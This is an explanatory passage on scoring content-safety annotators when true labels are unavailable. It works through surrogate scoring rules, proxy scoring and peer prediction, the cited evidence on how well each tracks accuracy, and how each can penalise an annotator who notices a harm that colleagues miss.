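The company can score confidence about the hidden fact using a surrogate label, a noisy stand-in for the truth with known error rates. It might be a colleague's label, with error rates estimated by the methods described earlier. Let z be 1 if the surrogate label is "harmful" and 0 if it is "harmless". Let e₀ be the share of harmless items with z = 1, and e₁ the share of harmful items with z = 0.

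Scoring annotators against the surrogate label z as if it were the truth gives them an incentive to misreport their confidence. If e₀ is 0.1 and e₁ is 0.2, an annotator who is certain that an item is harmful should expect z to match that judgment only 80% of the time. The annotator would get the best expected Brier score by stating an 80% probability of harm, and by stating 10% when certain that an item is harmless.

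Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, correct for this with a method from research on training AI models with noisy labels. Let S(p, y) be the Brier score for a stated probability p when the truth is y. The company needs two replacement scores, R₁ for when z is 1 and R₀ for when z is 0, that average out to the true score whether the item is harmful or harmless:

(1 − e₁) × R₁ + e₁ × R₀ = S(p, 1)

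e₀ × R₁ + (1 − e₀) × R₀ = S(p, 0)

Solving these two equations gives the surrogate scoring rule:

R₁ = [(1 − e₀) × S(p, 1) − e₁ × S(p, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R₀ = [(1 − e₁) × S(p, 0) − e₀ × S(p, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

We can check the result for a harmful item by substituting R₁ and R₀ into the first equation. The S(p, 0) terms cancel. In the numerator, the coefficients of S(p, 1) add up to (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₀ − e₁, so dividing by the denominator leaves S(p, 1). The same steps work for a harmless item.

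Suppose an annotator states 80%, so that the true Brier score is 0.04 if the item is harmful and 0.64 if it is harmless. With e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.2:

R₁ = (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64) / 0.7 = −0.131

R₀ = (0.8 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.7 = 0.726

If the item is harmful, the annotator receives −0.131 with probability 0.8 and 0.726 with probability 0.2, which averages 0.04. If it is harmless, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, and the average is 0.64. Both averages match the scores the annotator would have received from the true labels, which the company never learned.

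A single surrogate score means very little. It can be negative, which a real Brier score cannot, and an annotator who receives 0.726 learns only that a colleague passed the conversation. On harmful items, this annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 0.34, so the average over 100 such items has a standard error of 0.034, almost as large as the true score of 0.04. At a prevalence of 2%, an annotator would have to label about 5,000 conversations to see 100 harmful ones.

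When the company compares two annotators, it can reduce the noise by scoring both against the same surrogate labels. Suppose one annotator states 80% confidence and another 70% on the same harmful items. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.11 per item with shared surrogate labels, and 0.41 if the company draws a separate surrogate for each annotator.

### When the company misjudges the error rates

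The correction works only if the assumed error rates are right. In the table, the surrogate misses 20% of harmful items, but the company may assume a different figure. The first three columns of scores are for an annotator who states 80%.

| Assumed e₁ | R₁ | R₀ | Average on harmful items | Best statement for someone 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.035 | 0.715 | 0.115 | 52.5% |
| 0.2 (correct) | −0.131 | 0.726 | 0.040 | 60% |
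| 0.3 | −0.260 | 0.740 | −0.060 | 70% |

A company that overestimates its surrogate will blame annotators for the surrogate's misses and push them to understate harm, while one that underestimates it will push them to overstate harm. The average on harmless items stays correct at 0.64 in all three rows because e₀ is correct.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, checked estimated error rates against the truth in seven sets of human judgements. For questions about US state capitals, the estimates were within about four percentage points. For skin lesions, which are closer to safety labelling, the method estimated the surrogate's error rates at 29% and 13%, when they were actually 43% and 29%. The lesion set also had the largest errors in people's Brier scores, typically about 0.14, against 0.04 to 0.09 in the other six. If people misjudged the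 same lesions, we would expect the method to underestimate error rates, but Liu and Chen did not establish the cause.

Liu, Wang and Chen's guarantees assume that the items are similar enough for each annotator's error rates to stay the same, and that annotators keep the same reporting strategy throughout. The company must know whether more or fewer than half of the items are harmful, which is easy in most safety queues. Annotators' errors must also be independent given the true label. If annotators share other information that lets them coordinate their answers, no scoring method can guarantee honest reports without access to the true labels.

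### Proxy scoring

Proxy scoring replaces the missing outcome with a probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues developed it in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) so that forecasters would not have to wait months or years for a score. In the form where lower is better, the score is (p − t)², where p is the forecaster's stated probability and t is the proxy probability.

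The company doesn't need to know the proxy's error rates, but the proxy has to be unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average. Its random errors then add the same amount to every annotator's expected score, whatever confidence they state. If the proxy is biased, annotators can expect better scores when they share its bias.

Witkowski and colleagues used the forecasters' own average, m, and pushed it away from 50%:

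t = m² / [m² + (1 − m)²]

Averages of forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, so the adjustment moves them further from it, turning 70% into 84%. This could be dangerous when harm is rare, because the adjustment also turns 10% into about 1%. Suppose one in ten annotators is certain that a conversation is harmful and the other nine are certain that it is not. The proxy would treat that one annotator as almost certainly wrong. The company would therefore have to test the adjustment on audited conversations before using it for safety labels.

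### Peer prediction

Peer prediction is a broader family of methods that score people's reports by comparing them with other people's. Researchers designed most of them to reward honest reports when nobody can check the answers. Paying annotators for agreement alone would not achieve this, because they could agree perfectly by approving every item.

A common solution subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) adapts such a score to decide which sources to include in an AI-written summary. Applied to two annotators, it is:

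score = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

For the second term, the company compares one annotator's label on one conversation with the other's label on an unrelated conversation. Two annotators who pass every conversation score 1 − 1 = 0. The earlier pair, who each caught 70% of harmful conversations and flagged 3% of harmless ones at a prevalence of 2%, would score 0.935 − 0.917 = 0.018. If a perfect annotator replaced one of them, the score would rise only to 0.026. Over 1,000 conversations, chance could easily hide a difference this small.

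*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) examines how many shared items peer prediction needs to score annotators without the true label. It proves that, among scores that never reward people for scrambling their reports, no useful one can be estimated without bias from a fixed sample of three or fewer shared items. With four or five shared items and a yes-or-no label, only one kind of score can be. Safety annotators could easily share four or five conversations, but a precise score would require far more.

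Peer prediction of this kind also assumes similar items and independent errors, and it doesn't measure calibration. If two annotators flag the same conversations, they get the same agreement score even if one states 60% confidence for every flag and the other states 95%. Peer prediction can help identify annotators who recognise harm, but the company needs surrogate or proxy scoring to evaluate their stated confidence.

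### How well these scores tracked accuracy

In the broadest test, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, applied five scores (surrogate scoring, proxy scoring and three kinds of peer prediction) to 14 datasets of forecasting and quiz questions with known answers. All five tended to rank accurate people higher. About half of the people in the top 30% on any one score were in the top 30% on all five. Of that half, 60% were also in the top 30% for accuracy, compared with the 30% expected from choosing people at random.

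Wang and colleagues then averaged only the best-scoring people's forecasts, usually those of the top tenth and at least ten people. The table compares this with averaging everyone's forecasts in five of the datasets. The Brier scores are halved to match the earlier scale, on which someone who always states 50% scores 0.25. The ranges cover the five ways of choosing people.

| Questions | Majority right | Brier score, everyone | Brier score, top-scoring people |
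|---|---|---|---|
| World events | 92% | 0.09 | 0.03–0.04 |
| US capitals, one group | 74% | 0.17 | 0.05–0.06 |
| US capitals, another group | 58% | 0.23 | 0.16–0.23 |
| Skin lesions | 68% | 0.22 | 0.21–0.23 |
| Art prices | 62% | 0.24 | 0.26–0.27 |

The scores helped a lot where the majority was usually right, but they hardly helped with skin lesions and made the forecasts of art prices worse than stating 50% every time. These poor results weren't only due to majorities being wrong more often, since most of the scores helped the second group with capitals. People who know some capitals probably know others too, while the people judging art may all have relied on the same misleading impressions. Safety labels could resemble either case, depending on the harm.

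Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on 5,728 forecasts of world events by 426 people. When there were few questions, proxy scores predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on the actual outcomes. This is plausible because a single outcome is also noisy. Someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance will still get a poor score 30% of the time.

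Results from peer grading are less encouraging. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tested peer prediction scores using simulations and real data from students who graded each other's work. Most of the scores measured grading quality worse than simple alternatives did. Those that measured it best were the easiest to game, although adding a statistical model of how students grade sometimes improved both accuracy and resistance to gaming. In peer grading, each piece of work typically has only three to six graders, whereas the questions in each of the 14 forecasting datasets averaged at least 18 answers. A company should check its own scores against audited items before letting them affect anyone's pay.

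*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) used surrogate scores to give forecasters quick feedback. It asked people to forecast whether thousands of social science findings would hold up if researchers repeated the studies. Only about 250 of the findings would be tested, and results would take a year, so the project awarded monthly prizes by surrogate score. Participation rose after the prizes began. The organisers acknowledged that they could not tell whether the winners were the best forecasters, and they do not report whether the scores made participants more accurate.

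### The annotator who sees a new harm

All these methods can penalise an annotator for noticing something that colleagues miss. In the earlier example, three annotators all marked the same 40 polite requests as safe among 200 harmful conversations. Each annotator missed 30% of the harmful conversations, but the statistical model estimated that each missed only 13%.

Suppose the company uses their labels as surrogates to score two new annotators, with lower scores being better. One states 90% for all 200 harmful conversations. The other states 90% for the 160 with familiar warning signs and 5% for the polite requests.

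| Average score on the 200 harmful conversations | Recognises every harm | Shares the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| True Brier score | 0.010 | 0.189 |
| Surrogate score, with the true miss rate of 30% | 0.010 | −0.167 |
| Surrogate score, with the estimated miss rate of 13% | 0.172 | −0.002 |

The better annotator gets the worse score in both versions. Even with the correct miss rate, the score overrates the annotator who shares the surrogate's blind spot, because their errors are not independent of the surrogate's. With the estimated miss rate, the score also underrates the annotator who recognises every harm. If the company used these scores as feedback, it would teach the better annotator to stop flagging the polite requests.

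Experiments with AI models have shown a similar problem. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a system that estimates a language model's confidence from records of its past successes and failures. Replacing the true results with the model's own majority answer raised confidence by 13 to 25 percentage points on questions where that answer was wrong. But labels from a language model that judged the answers without seeing the correct ones worked almost as well as the true labels, and agreed with them 91% of the time. For safety labels, this suggests taking the surrogate from the account-based system mentioned earlier, which doesn't share the annotators' habits, though it will still miss the stalker if all the relevant evidence is in the conversation.

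Defenders of peer prediction reply that it doesn't have to reward conformity. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, scores an answer by how much it helps a third party predict someone else's answer. A person who solves a tricky problem can often predict the mistakes others will make, but someone who falls for the trick can't predict the solver's answer. Similarly, the annotator who spots the stalker might explain that colleagues will approve the request because of its tone.

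This works only if the annotator can give an explanation and the third party can use it, since the label "harmful" alone is little help in predicting what others will do. The annotator also gets no credit if colleagues pass every polite request, because anyone could have predicted their labels without the annotator's help.

Another approach is to ask people to predict others' answers, then favour the answer that is more popular than they predicted. If two of 20 annotators flag a request and the group expected fewer than one to do so, the company should take the flags seriously. But if each annotator mistakenly flags 3% of harmless conversations, nearly half of those conversations will get at least one flag from a group of 20, so a lone correct flag will be hard to distinguish from a mistaken one. Wang and colleagues tested a version that produces probabilities. On the seven datasets where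 they could use it, it was on average no more accurate than the mean of everyone's forecasts.

Random expert checks avoid the need for peers. *Replication Markets* used a version of this for bets on its findings. Each finding had a known chance of selection for a repeat study, and the payout on a selected finding was divided by that chance. A company could have experts check half of the conversations in which one annotator is far more confident of harm than the others, and 2% of the rest. Using the same kind of weighting as in the earlier audits would make the annotator's expected score equal the score from checking every conversation, whatever colleagues thought.

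If one annotator recognised all 40 polite requests, the experts would see about 20 of them. The scores would still be noisy, because a single mistake among the rest would count 50 times. The experts might also share the blind spot and miss the danger unless they read the annotator's reasons. Those reasons could also persuade them to flag something harmless, so they should label each conversation both before and after reading the reasons.
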